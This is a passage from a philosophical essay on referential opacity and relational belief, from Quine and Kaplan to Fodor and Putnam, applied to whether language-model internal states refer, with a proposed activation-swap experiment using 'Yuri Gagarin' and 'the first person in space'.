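The condition on origin excludes "the shortest spy" because the woman in Lisbon, whom the phrase denotes, had no part in how Ralph came to use it. It also excludes "Newman 1", Kaplan's name for the first child to be born in the twenty-second century, because that child does not exist yet and so has had no effect on anyone.

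The vividness condition handles cases like that of Sherlock Holmes examining a murder victim. The phrase "the murderer" denotes the murderer. It is also a name of the murderer for Holmes, because the murderer caused what Holmes is looking at. If denotation and origin were enough, there would already be someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. Kaplan thinks a report that there is such a person "should presage an arrest and not the mere certification of homicide". As Holmes gathers evidence, his description may become vivid enough to make the report true.

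Kaplan points out that one of his remedies, standard names, works only for abstract objects, and the other, the condition on origin, works only for objects that can start a causal chain. The number nine can't start one, so if Kaplan is right, neither a word nor anything else can stand for nine because of a causal chain from nine itself.

### Two people taken for one

Suppose Fred tries to deceive Ralph by introducing a man called Wyman to him as "Ortcutt". Ralph sees Wyman in front of him, so for Ralph "Ortcutt" becomes a name of Wyman. But Fred learned the name as Ortcutt's, so through Fred it is also a name of Ortcutt. Kaplan compares this to a trick photograph that shows one man's head on another man's body.

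Mixtures like this make it hard to meet the requirement that a name denote someone. Ralph's most vivid name for a person contains everything he believes about that person, and a single false belief is enough to make the description fit nobody. We could say that the name denotes whoever fits it best, but then we could never say that there are two people whom Ralph takes for one.

Kaplan prefers to remove the errors. He looks for the largest part of the name that comes entirely from one person and denotes that person. He calls this part a core, and if it is still vivid, it represents the person to Ralph. A mixed name can have more than one core. Ralph's "Ortcutt" might combine a face and a handshake from Wyman with an address and a job from Ortcutt.

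Ralph can also mistake one person for two, as he does with Ortcutt. Someone might have one vivid name that describes Bertrand Russell as a logician and another that describes him as a social critic, but nothing in their mind that settles whether both names are of the same man. Kaplan thinks we could exclude such cases only by demanding names without gaps, and hardly anyone has a name like that even for a close friend.

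This makes "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" ambiguous. Suppose Ralph begins to wonder about the man at the beach and suspends judgment. The sentence can then mean either of two things:

- ∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) & not: Ralph B ⌜α is a spy⌝]
- not: ∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) & Ralph B ⌜α is a spy⌝]

The upper formula is true if some name represents Ortcutt to Ralph and Ralph doesn't accept "is a spy" under that name. "The man seen at the beach" would be such a name. The lower formula is true only if Ralph doesn't accept "is a spy" under any name of Ortcutt. It is false because he accepts "is a spy" under "the man in the brown hat". Quine's notation leaves out the names, so it can't distinguish these readings.

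### Whether the name must be vivid

Ralph's few glimpses of the man in the brown hat give him little detail, and Kaplan grants that one could quibble over whether Ralph's names for Ortcutt are vivid. Salmon thinks that "the man in the brown hat" is plainly not vivid, so Kaplan's analysis implies that Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy. This is wrong, since Ralph suspects the very man he saw. Cohen gives two more counterexamples: an amnesiac who thinks "I am hungry", and someone who hears a voice on the telephone and thinks "You sound like Lauren Bacall". Each has a belief about a particular person but does not seem to have a vivid name for that person.

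Salmon proposes dropping vividness and keeping the condition on origin. To explain the case of Holmes's murderer, he distinguishes believing something *of* a person from having a belief about who that person is. A witness can pick a thief out of a police line-up without realizing that the thief is a senior member of the House of Representatives. Similarly, Holmes believes of the murderer that he is the murderer, but doesn't yet have a view about who he is. Holmes needs such a view before the police can arrest anyone, but he can have a belief about the murderer without it.

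Robin Jeshion proposes the opposite, keeping vividness and dropping the condition on origin. Salmon objects that anyone could then acquire beliefs about the shortest spy by adding detail to the description. Jeshion's account weakens this objection because it also requires the object to be significant to the thinker, and detail alone doesn't make it so. Still, Salmon's treatment of Holmes is convincing. Vividness seems to measure how much Ralph could tell the FBI about a person, rather than whether his belief is about that person.

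### Whether any description will do

Quine withdrew exportation as a general rule after Kaplan's criticism. Later, in "Intensions Revisited" (1977), he considered allowing it only when the believer knows who the person in question is. But what counts as knowing this depends on the occasion, since we may want a name for a face or a face for a name. In 1956 Quine had called the difference between suspecting a particular person and believing that there are spies "vast", but he now concluded that it is empty apart from such practical interests.

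Sean Crawford, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited* (2008), objects that a person can be related to a thing without knowing which thing it is. In Quine's own paper, a sportsman, Ernest, may be hunting a particular lion that has escaped from a circus. This does not imply that Ernest could recognize the lion. If Crawford is right, the vagueness of "knowing who" is no reason to give up the notion of relational belief.

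Ernest Sosa defended unrestricted exportation in 1970. On his analysis, a person believes about x that it is F if and only if the person believes some sentence of the form "a is F" in which "a" denotes x. Sosa accepted that Ralph believes the shortest spy to be a spy, but held that saying so is misleading in most contexts.

In some contexts, such reports do sound natural. Suppose a club secretary believes that the oldest member gets in free, without knowing who that is. Someone who knows that the oldest member is Susan could tell Susan, "The secretary believes that you get in free." Tomasz Zyglewicz, in a chapter of Stalmaszczyk and Hinton's *Philosophical Approaches to Language and Communication* (2022), quotes a similar defence by Howard Burdick. Burdick grants that a man is a buffoon if he claims to know something about the oldest spy but turns out to know only that he is a spy, but he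 isn't sure that the man is "an ungrammatical buffoon".

Kripke argued that unrestricted exportation has much worse results. *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation* (Tayebi 2019) sets out his argument. Suppose Ralph believes that Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for Moscow, is a spy. Ralph also has some false belief, say that Lisbon is the capital of Spain. If asked, he would agree that "the thing that is Philby if Lisbon is the capital of Spain, and the Eiffel Tower if it is not" is a spy. Lisbon is not the capital of Spain, so this description denotes the Eiffel Tower. By exportation, Ralph believes the Eiffel Tower to be a spy. The same argument implies that he believes anything else he can name to be a spy.

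Kaplan's conditions don't clearly prevent this. The description denotes the Eiffel Tower, and it contains a name that Ralph acquired through a causal chain leading back to the tower. Kaplan allowed one name to be of two things, as "Ortcutt" was of both Ortcutt and Wyman. The description may also be vivid if Ralph knows Paris well.

Tayebi replies that Ralph has Philby in mind when he accepts the odd sentence. Ralph uses the description only to pick out Philby, as someone might say "the man drinking a martini" about a man whose glass contains water. Read this way, the report is not about the tower. Tayebi doubts that Ralph also has a general belief about whatever fits the description. If he does, Tayebi thinks the case is like that of the shortest spy, for which defenders of exportation already have an answer. But their answer is that such reports are true but misleading, so it would still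 be true, in a sense, that Ralph believes the Eiffel Tower to be a spy.

Zyglewicz instead restricts exportation, using an idea from Sosa's later work. He groups the descriptions that Ralph takes to fit the same individual, and counts only those that Ralph did not derive from others in the group. Ralph accepts the odd description only because he already believes that Philby is a spy, so the belief is about Philby. This gives the right result without Kaplan's causal condition. But it still makes the belief about the shortest spy a belief about the woman in Lisbon, though only weakly, because Ralph has few other descriptions of her.

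Kripke denied that we need any principle for deriving relational belief from notional belief. Yablo (2013), in *Review of Philosophical Troubles*, illustrates this with the example of a suspect, someone the authorities think might have committed the crime. Police announce that they have a suspect, and prosecutors send warning letters to the targets of an investigation, although nobody can define exactly what makes someone a suspect. Mathematicians rely on a similar distinction. A function is computable if a mechanical procedure can determine its value for any input. The phrase "the value of the function for this input" always denotes the right number, but nobody would say that giving this phrase as an answer counts as computing the value.

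### Whether a causal link is needed

John Hawthorne and David Manley reject Kaplan's requirement of a causal link, along with every other requirement that a thinker be acquainted with an object to think about it. Abbott (2013), in a review of their *The Reference Book*, describes their reply to the argument from spies. They say that "There is one person whom Ralph believes to be a spy" differs from "Ralph believes that at least one person is a spy" because the first attributes a singular belief to Ralph, a belief about one particular person. They are right that we can explain this difference without acquaintance, but their reply doesn't explain why Ralph has a singular belief about the man in the brown hat and none about the shortest spy.

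The second argument Hawthorne and Manley criticize is about Neptune. Suppose that Urbain Le Verrier, who inferred the planet's existence from the orbit of Uranus, had stipulated that "Neptune" would name whatever planet was disturbing that orbit. He could then apparently know, without looking through a telescope, that if exactly one planet was responsible, it was Neptune. It seems wrong that he could learn something about a particular planet just by introducing a name. Defenders of acquaintance conclude that Le Verrier could not yet think about Neptune itself. Hawthorne and Manley reply by imagining that he could magically reach into space and touch the planet as he named it. His knowledge would seem just as suspicious, so the lack of a causal link can't be what made it suspicious.

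This weakens one argument for a causal condition, but it does not show that the condition is false, because how Le Verrier could *know* something by stipulation is a separate question from what his thought is about.

Kaplan later moved away from the condition. In 1968 he refused to adopt any theory of names that would let him gain beliefs about an unborn child by naming it Newman 1. In his later paper "Dthat", as Cohen explains, he held that a speaker could assert something of the first child to be born in the twenty-first century, who had not yet been born. The invented word "dthat" turns a description into a term that refers directly to whatever fits the description. Cohen calls this a "sleight of hand", because the speaker knows no more about the child than before.

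In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan applied direct reference to exportation. He argued that words like "I" and "you" refer directly, so they are never inside the opaque part of a belief report. He compared exporting them to the Zen riddle of how to get a goose out of a bottle, whose answer is "It's out!" According to Crawford, Kaplan gave up this view in "Afterthoughts" (1989), partly because of worries about knowing who someone is.

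Salmon reads the later Kaplan as holding that naming Newman 1 is enough to let us think about the child. Salmon also accepts direct reference, but he disagrees that naming is enough. In his view, anyone who introduces the name can use it to assert that Newman 1 will be born in the twenty-second century. The assertion is about that particular child, but the speaker has no belief about the child.

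## What follows for internal states, and what does not

The substitution test applies to sentences. An internal state is a list of numbers that has no position for a name and is neither true nor false, so neither the test nor the concept of referential opacity applies to it.

Given this objection, we can't conclude that the vector for "nine" in a belief report doesn't refer just because the word fails the test there. A name can fail the test and still refer to its usual object, as "Giorgione" does in Quine's example. Even if the word didn't refer, we couldn't conclude anything about the vector, which is a different thing.

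The vector for "nine" may well differ between a belief report and a plain sentence. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". But the vectors for "nine" after "She counted" and after "He bought" also differ, and nobody would infer that the two vectors are about different numbers.

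The objection doesn't rule out every argument from sentences to internal states. Philosophers have often drawn conclusions about minds from the opacity of belief reports, and an argument that worked for minds might also work for models.

### From opaque reports to minds

Franz Brentano (1838–1917) held that being about something distinguishes the mental from the physical. Roderick Chisholm, in *Intentional Inexistence* (1957), restated this as a claim about the sentences we need for describing minds. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" can be true even if there are no honest men, whereas "Diogenes sits in his tub" requires a tub. "James believes there are tigers in India" also leaves open whether there are any. Chisholm's last criterion is that such sentences fail the substitution test. In 1944, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would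 succeed Truman was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man.

Chisholm held that we can describe everything merely physical without sentences like these, but that to describe beliefs and desires we need either such sentences or special psychological terms. He granted that we might say a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12. But we could say instead that if someone presses the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12".

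Failing the substitution test does not by itself show that a sentence describes a mental state. "It is necessary that nine is greater than five" and "'Cicero' has six letters" both fail it, and neither describes anyone's mind.

Chisholm's wider thesis seems to group language models with the cash register. We can replace "The model knows that Paris is in France" with a description of the arithmetic that leads from a question to an answer. The description would be extremely long, but Chisholm asked only whether we can do without the psychological sentence. But someone who thinks chemistry describes brains just as completely will not accept this as a difference between models and people.

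John Searle, in *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts* (1983), argues that studying the logic of belief reports is the wrong way to find out what beliefs are like. He distinguishes intentionality, with a t, from intensionality, with an s, which is a logical feature of words and sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of the same animals but have different intensions because "heart" and "kidney" differ in meaning. Searle argues that reports of beliefs can be intensional even when the beliefs are not.

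Hegel's belief that nine is greater than five, for example, stays true whether we call the number "nine" or "the number of planets", but the change of wording turns our report of what he believed from true to false. The sentence "The thermostat believes that the room is too cold" likewise contains an opaque position because of the word "believes", whatever is inside the thermostat. If people say that a model believes something about Paris, the opacity of their sentence is no evidence about the model's vectors.

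Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, used substitution to question whether dogs have beliefs. In an example he took from Norman Malcolm, a dog chasing a cat doesn't see it swerve and run up a maple, and barks up a nearby oak instead. We say the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He therefore found it hard to say which of several quite different beliefs the dog has. We could say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, but Davidson thought this still implies that the dog has some way of picking out the tree.

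Davidson gave other arguments that only creatures with language have beliefs, but the argument from substitution is weak, because the difficulty may lie in English. A dog might sort trees in a way that no English phrase matches, and then we would lack the words to report accurately what it believes. The argument is weaker still against language models, since we can ask a model which descriptions it accepts. Davidson declined to say whether computers' origin is the only thing that prevents them from being rational.

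### Sorting states by their form

Jerry Fodor's "Methodological Solipsism" (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, is the most relevant to language models because it is about computation. Fodor considers the view that thinking consists of operations on mental representations, and that these operations depend only on the representations' form, roughly their shape, and not on whether they are true or what they refer to. He calls this restriction the formality condition.

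Fodor then asks when two beliefs count as the same. What he calls transparent sorting counts the belief that the Morning Star rises in the East and the belief that the Evening Star does as one belief, since both are about Venus, while opaque sorting counts them as two. "Transparent" and "opaque" usually describe sentences, and a glossary printed with the paper defines "transparent" as a property of sentential contexts. Fodor extends the terms to ways of counting beliefs, and he insists that he isn't describing two kinds of belief.

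He argues that psychologists need opaque sorting to explain what people do. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. We would expect him to court her if he thought of her as "Jocasta", but to act very differently if he thought of her as "my Mum". We could not predict his behavior from knowing only which woman he wanted to marry.

The formality condition also rules out transparent sorting, because two expressions can refer to the same thing without sharing a form. Fodor finds it inconceivable that any system of representations, except perhaps one in God's mind, could give the same form to all expressions that refer to the same thing.

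Fodor was writing about human psychology and the programs of the 1970s, but a language model meets his condition automatically. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" enter it as different tokens with different vectors, and every later step depends on those vectors and the model's parameters, with no further influence from Venus. Fodor's argument concerns all pairs of such expressions at once, so it doesn't require the vectors for these two names to stay far apart. A model trained on many astronomy texts could compute vectors for them that are alike in most ways that affect its answers.

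States sorted by form may still refer. A clerk can sort letters by the colour of their envelopes, and the letters will still be addressed to people. Fodor makes the same point about minds, arguing that mental representations may refer even if mental operations have no access to what those representations refer to.

But he denied that computation alone could make them refer. He imagines a machine that answers baseball questions. Someone types "Who had the most wins by a National League pitcher since Dizzy Dean?", and it prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28." In Fodor's view, the machine has not referred to Roberts. A programmer may read the output as a statement about Roberts, but that reading has no effect on the calculation. When Fodor thinks that Roberts won 28, he is thinking about Roberts, presumably because of how the two of them are causally situated in the world.

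Fodor doubted that anyone could turn this into a science. Laws connecting thinkers with salt would have to describe salt in chemical terms, as NaCl, and laws for everything else people think about would need the terms of the relevant science. Psychologists would therefore have to wait for all the other sciences to finish. This is a reason to doubt that we will soon have general laws of reference, but we can still establish what a particular thought is about, as people could for thoughts about salt long before they knew any chemistry.

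Another of his examples shows that form alone doesn't determine what a thought is about. Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill," but Sam's thought is about Sam and Misha's is about Misha, so one may be true while the other is false. Likewise, if two people in different cities each start a conversation with a language model by typing "My brother feels faint," the model computes the same vectors both times, although the sentences are about different men. If those vectors are about anyone's brother, something besides their numerical values must determine whose brother they are about.

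### Whether hidden nodes mean anything

Some critics think that nothing could do this, because hidden nodes, the nodes between a network's input and output, have no inherent meaning. Søgaard counts Landgrebe and Smith among those who blame the opacity of networks on this lack of meaning. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argue that people spontaneously assign meaning to the objects and events around them. They argue that people do this by relying on properties of the data that derive from those objects and events, and that networks make no use of these properties.

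Their evidence includes an image classifier that recognized a flagpole but called it a Labrador after a very slight change to the picture. In January 2019, Google Translate produced "We have ordered flour to run" from a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run, because "Mehl" is also the German word for flour.

Translation systems have improved greatly since 2019, and attention can preserve the relations between words, which Landgrebe and Smith wrote are lost when a sentence is encoded as a vector. Their conclusion doesn't depend on either point, because they define meaning as the relevance to human thoughts and actions that people attribute to what they encounter through the senses. By this definition, a vector has no meaning unless people give it some, however well the system translates. The definition doesn't settle whether a vector refers, since referring to something is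 different from being relevant to someone.

Søgaard replies that scientists routinely use variables like hidden nodes. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and multiplying it by velocity gives momentum. A hidden node that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than mass. Scientists also use latent variables, which they infer rather than measure directly, to study things like black holes and bias in medical diagnosis. A small decision tree is still easy to follow if one of its conditions uses mass instead of volume and density. Søgaard concludes that hidden nodes alone don't make a model opaque.

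This is a good explanation of what makes networks opaque, and it helps a little with the question of meaning. A node that always held the product of volume and density would track mass even if nobody had labeled it, so the lack of a label doesn't show that a node stands for nothing.

But the reply leaves the main question about meaning open. The product of volume and density stands for a property of an object only because volume and density already do. A language model's inputs are tokens, so by the same reasoning its hidden nodes stand for complicated properties of text, such as whether a belief verb came earlier. They would stand for properties of people and planets only if the tokens kept their usual reference inside the model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of models trained only on text are ever about dogs or uranium, or only about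 patterns in language.

A latent variable can also be useful without standing for anything. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which accounted for many observations but did not exist.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, explains that people misunderstand one another because they use "representation" in two senses. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often call a pattern of activity a representation if it helps produce behaviour. In this functional sense, a network's hidden layers obviously contain representations. Philosophers of science more often mean that one thing stands for another. A network's inputs and outputs do this when people read them as, say, heights and weights. But Duede argues that the evidence did not justify a general belief that the hidden parts stand for individual aspects of the world.

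Duede compares networks with a method physicists have used to simulate fluids on a grid, in discrete time steps. The simulation represents the large-scale flow, but many of its parts correspond to nothing in the fluid. Similarly, a language model might represent the world as a whole without containing any vector that stands for Paris. Duede adds that because networks are opaque, we cannot settle this just by looking inside. Epistemic opacity does bear on reference here, but only by making it harder to find out whether internal states refer.

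### Three hypotheses about an internal state

If inspection isn't enough, researchers can alter a state and see what changes. Kaplan's classification of occurrences suggests three hypotheses to test, although he applied it only to words. An example is the state a model computes for "Yuri Gagarin", the name of the Soviet cosmonaut who became the first person in space in 1961.

On the accidental hypothesis, the state reflects only which tokens make up Gagarin's name, and the man himself is as irrelevant to it as the number nine is to the word "canines". On the shifted hypothesis, the state stands for something other than Gagarin, such as his name or its sense. It might do so in every context or, as Frege held for words, only in contexts like belief reports. On the ordinary hypothesis, the state stands for Gagarin himself in every context.

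These hypotheses make different predictions about a swap, in which a researcher replaces an internal state with one taken from another input. Suppose that a model reads: "Mary has read that Yuri Gagarin was born in Klushino. She has no idea who the first person in space was." The researcher then asks one of two questions:

- Plain: "Was Yuri Gagarin born in Klushino?"
- Belief: "Does Mary believe that Yuri Gagarin was born in Klushino?"

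The right answer to both is "Yes". The researcher also runs the model on the same question with "the first person in space" in place of the name. At some layer, they replace the state for the last token of "Yuri Gagarin" with the state for the last token of "the first person in space", which can reflect the whole phrase. The model then finishes the calculation and gives a probability for "Yes".

| Hypothesis | Plain question | Belief question |
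|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The effect depends only on how different the two strings of tokens are | Same as for the plain question |
| Shifted in belief reports only | "Yes" stays | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Shifted everywhere, to the expression | Depends on what the model has stored about the new expression | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Ordinary | "Yes" stays | "Yes" stays |

The ordinary hypothesis predicts no change because both states would contribute the same man. If that were right and nothing else in the model encoded the wording, the model would answer that Mary believes the first person in space was born in Klushino, even though she has no idea who that was. So if a model answers the two versions of the belief question differently without any swap, it must encode the wording somewhere.

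On Frege's version of the shifted hypothesis, both states stand for Gagarin in the plain question, so exchanging them does not change the answer. In the belief question they stand for different senses, and Mary accepts the sentence under only one of them.

Almost any swap will change the probabilities slightly, so the researcher should compare the sizes of the changes. Suppose the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the plain question and from 0.90 to 0.30 for the belief question. The drops are 0.05 and 0.60, so the belief context adds 0.55. Frege's version predicts a large difference like this, while the accidental and ordinary hypotheses predict a difference near zero.

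Another swap can distinguish the accidental hypothesis from the ordinary one. "The first person on the Moon" is very similar to "the first person in space" as a string of tokens, but it describes Neil Armstrong, who was born in Ohio. If the states are accidental, both phrases should have about the same effect on the answer to the plain question. If the states refer in the ordinary way, only the phrase about the Moon should change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

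A state might also have two roles at once, as the name "Giorgione" does in Quine's example. Some of the numbers in a vector could pick out the man while others record the wording. After a swap, a model that worked this way would still answer "Yes" to the plain question but change its answer to the belief question, which is also what Frege's version predicts. Swapping whole states therefore cannot show whether reference shifts in belief reports or is just not *purely* ordinary there. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to swap only part of the vector.

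### What else could explain the results

A model might not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. The swap could then change its answer to the plain question, but this wouldn't show that either state fails to refer. Ralph gave different answers under two names, though both referred to Ortcutt. The researcher should therefore first check that the model can name the first person in space and say what Gagarin was the first to do.

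Even with this check, the swap shows only whether the model treats two expressions as standing for the same person. If every book had credited the wrong cosmonaut with the first flight, a model trained on those books would treat that man's name as interchangeable with "the first person in space". It would pass the test even though the two expressions refer to different people. We should expect this if Fodor is right that computation has no access to reference.

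Training also makes models sensitive to wording. In ordinary text, "the first person in space was" often comes before "Yuri", which would be a strange continuation of "Yuri Gagarin was". To predict text well, a model has to give different probabilities after the two phrases, even if it treats both as referring to the same man. So a change in its output does not always mean that substitution has failed. Comparing only the answers "Yes" and "No" reduces this problem.

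A follower of Smullyan would add that "the first person in space" is a description, not a name. Using "Cicero" and "Tully" would avoid that objection, but "Tully" is so rare in modern text that any difference might reflect how often the model had seen each name.

An unchanged answer can mislead too. The states for later tokens may have taken information from the original name before the layer where the researcher makes the swap. The answer would then stay the same whatever the replacement, even if it were the phrase about the Moon. The belief question is also ambiguous. On the relational reading, Mary *does* believe the first person in space to have been born in Klushino, because she believes it of Gagarin. A model that keeps answering "Yes" may be answering on that reading.

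Finally, a lookup table could pass the test. Suppose a program has one table that turns "Yuri Gagarin" into the code 17a and "the first person in space" into 17b, and another that lists an answer for each combination of question and code. The answers to plain questions depend only on the number, while the answers to belief questions also depend on the letter. Exchanging 17a and 17b would give exactly the results that Frege's version predicts. If the code 17 refers to Gagarin at all, it does so because the programmer assigned it to him, but nobody assigns the vectors in a language model to anything.

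The test would work just as well for a name that refers to nothing. "Santa Claus" and "Father Christmas" are interchangeable in most plain sentences, but not in reports about a child who has heard only one of the names. Fodor's paper describes a similar case, a program by Terry Winograd that moved and talked about toy blocks. There were no real blocks, but the programmer had set up the machine's memory as if there were. The calculations would have been the same with real blocks.

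So passing would be evidence about inferential semantics. It would show that a model treats two expressions for a person as equivalent when the facts about that person matter, and distinguishes them when someone's knowledge of that person matters. People must be able to do this to understand belief reports, and a model that did it for thousands of unfamiliar names and sentences would be hard to dismiss as a lookup table. This should count in the model's favour for anyone who takes understanding to be reliable competence, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who also requires an inner life, because none of the hypotheses is about experience.

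A language model's failure to track who knows what under which name would show less than success would. People make such mistakes too, and we do not conclude that their thoughts are about nobody.

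## Whether structure alone can fix what a state refers to

A model that treats "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" as interchangeable gets one relation between expressions right, and large models get a vast number right. Several philosophers have argued that structure alone, however many relations it includes, can never leave only one way to match a model's states with things in the world. Computer scientists, meanwhile, have found that models trained on different languages, and even on text and images, arrange their states in similar ways.

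### Symbols without things

In 1980, John Searle published a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese. The man sits in a room and follows an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones he receives. People outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the characters. Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself for intentionality. His thought experiment is mainly about understanding, though, and the characters the man copies may still refer to things, as a word on a star chart does.

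Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment (2020) is closer to the question of reference. An octopus eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. As Piantadosi and Hill retell the story, the octopus wouldn't know what to look for if it had to find a coconut. It knows which words go with "coconut", but not what any of them refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning comes mostly from relations between concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or of pheromones if ants used stamps, because what makes something a stamp is its role in paying for a delivery. They add that we can determine the reference if we have the right relations. That is plausible for someone who already knows what letters and payments are, but the octopus doesn't start with that knowledge.

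### Reinterpreting every name at once

Quine's best-known argument about reference, which is separate from his work on opacity, appears in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at those. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the word translated as "same" might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

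*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) and *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) apply this argument to AI. Both give the example of an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in pictures of wolves. But that mistake came from too little evidence, and we can expose it by showing the classifier a wolf on grass. Quine's linguist could have all the evidence there is and still not know whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, which no picture could separate.

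Quine later generalized the argument with what he called proxy functions, which pair every object with another, such as the region of space it occupies. If we reinterpret all names and predicates in terms of the paired objects, every sentence keeps its truth value. Hilary Putnam used the same idea in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to show that "cat" could refer to cherries and "mat" to trees without changing the truth value of any sentence.

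For example, Oslo is north of Rome, and both are north of Cairo. We can reinterpret the names so that "Oslo" refers to Rome, "Rome" to Cairo, and "Cairo" to Oslo. We write π(x) for the city that replaces x, so π(Oslo) = Rome. We also reinterpret "is north of" so that it is true of π(x) and π(y), in that order, exactly when x is north of y. It is then true of three ordered pairs: Rome and Cairo, Cairo and Oslo, and Rome and Oslo.

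| Sentence | Cities on the usual reading | Cities on the new reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Rome | Oslo, Rome | Rome, Cairo | True |
| Rome is north of Cairo | Rome, Cairo | Cairo, Oslo | True |
| Oslo is north of Cairo | Oslo, Cairo | Rome, Oslo | True |
| Rome is north of Oslo | Rome, Oslo | Cairo, Rome | False |
| Cairo is north of Rome | Cairo, Rome | Oslo, Cairo | False |
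| Cairo is north of Oslo | Cairo, Oslo | Oslo, Rome | False |

Every sentence has kept its truth value, even though every name now refers to something different. The same is true of longer sentences. "None of the cities is north of Oslo" now means that no city has the new relation to Rome, which is true because Rome isn't second in any of the three pairs. Logicians can extend this step by step to every sentence built with "not", "and" and "something". Putnam extended it to sentences about necessity by reinterpreting the words for each possible situation.

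The reinterpretation in Putnam's theorem changes what words refer to without changing the text. A model trained only on that text would therefore have the same parameters and compute the same vectors under either interpretation. If "Oslo" refers to Oslo rather than Rome, something other than the text and the vectors must make it so.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we learn only about the structure of the outside world through perception. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. So for any three things, say a spoon, a piano and the Moon, some relation puts them in a line, as "is north of" does with the cities. Anyone who knows only that some relation has this structure knows only that there are at least three things. By the same reasoning, we learn very little from the fact that a model's states share a structure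 with the world under some relation or other.

Søgaard answers that the match is not trivial for language models, because the relation between their vectors is fixed as cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Suppose the angles between a model's vectors for the three cities are proportional to the real distances, about 2,000 km from Oslo to Rome, 2,100 km from Rome to Cairo and 3,700 km from Oslo to Cairo. The new reading then fails, because it pairs the two vectors that are farthest apart with Rome and Oslo. Swapping only Oslo and Cairo would almost work, since Rome is about equally far from both, but adding Madrid would rule that out too.

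This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, but it fixes the relation only on the model's side. We chose to compare the angles with distances in kilometers. The angles would match the rearranged "distance" that goes with the new reading just as well, so they give us no reason to prefer kilometers.

### The "ambiguity barrier"

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses a similar idea to argue that language models cannot understand what they write. Nissani treats a language as a one-to-one map between a set of concepts and a vocabulary. The way a community speaks determines how probable each word is in each context, and a language model learns only these probabilities.

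Nissani then imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. They could still have the same number of concepts, and therefore of words. The words could have approximately equal probabilities, and since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, the words themselves could be the same too. Training on the humans' text would give a model no information about whether a word stands for a human concept or an ant one. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from any concepts.

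The weak step is the claim that the probabilities match, which the paper defends with the maxim "what exists, is possible". The existence of human speech patterns shows that they are possible for humans, but not that ants with entirely different concepts could have the same ones. Putnam's argument avoids this problem because it requires only a second interpretation of the same text, not a second community of speakers.

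But Putnam's argument applies to people too. Nissani exempts them because they learn concepts along with words, and cites brain cells that respond to one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, across different kinds of stimulus. The firing of such a cell is itself an internal state, though, so we can ask what makes it about her. If a different world could produce the same words, it could presumably produce the same pattern of firing.

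Nissani could answer that the cell fires because of Aniston, and the paper does count relations to the physical world as part of what people learn. People's states could then still refer, but because of the causal link rather than structure alone. Nissani would still have to show that models have no such link, although people wrote their training text and often did so because of what they had seen. A model also doesn't need to be able to tell which world its words come from, just as a photograph of one twin is of that twin even if nobody can tell from the picture which one it is.

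Quine accepted that his argument applies to everyone, including himself. When we say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, we take our own language for granted. If the argument shows that a model's states don't refer, it shows the same about our thoughts, so anyone who wants to deny reference only to models needs a different argument.

### Maps, dictionaries and translated vectors

Experiments show how much structure models recover from text. In a study that Søgaard cites, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the internal states of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's states. Their probes could estimate where a place is, or when a historical figure lived, from the model's states for the name. But Gurnee and Tegmark had trained the probes on the true coordinates and dates of other places and people, so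 the researchers supplied the link between the states and real places and times.

Other methods need no such examples. Søgaard describes how researchers extracted bilingual dictionaries from vectors trained separately on two languages. At first they used a few dozen word pairs, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, to find a map from one set of vectors to the other. Later they dropped the pairs and trained two networks against each other. One network maps the English vectors into the German space, and the other is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from real German ones. When the second network can no longer distinguish them, the English vector for "dog" should lie close to the German one for "Hund".

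Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. The inference is doubtful. If "dog" is related to "bark" and "puppy" much as "Hund" is to "bellen" and "Welpe", the two networks of relations could line up even if neither was connected to the world. If we reinterpreted both languages in Putnam's way, so that "dog" and "Hund" both referred to cherries, the dictionary would still pair the words correctly.

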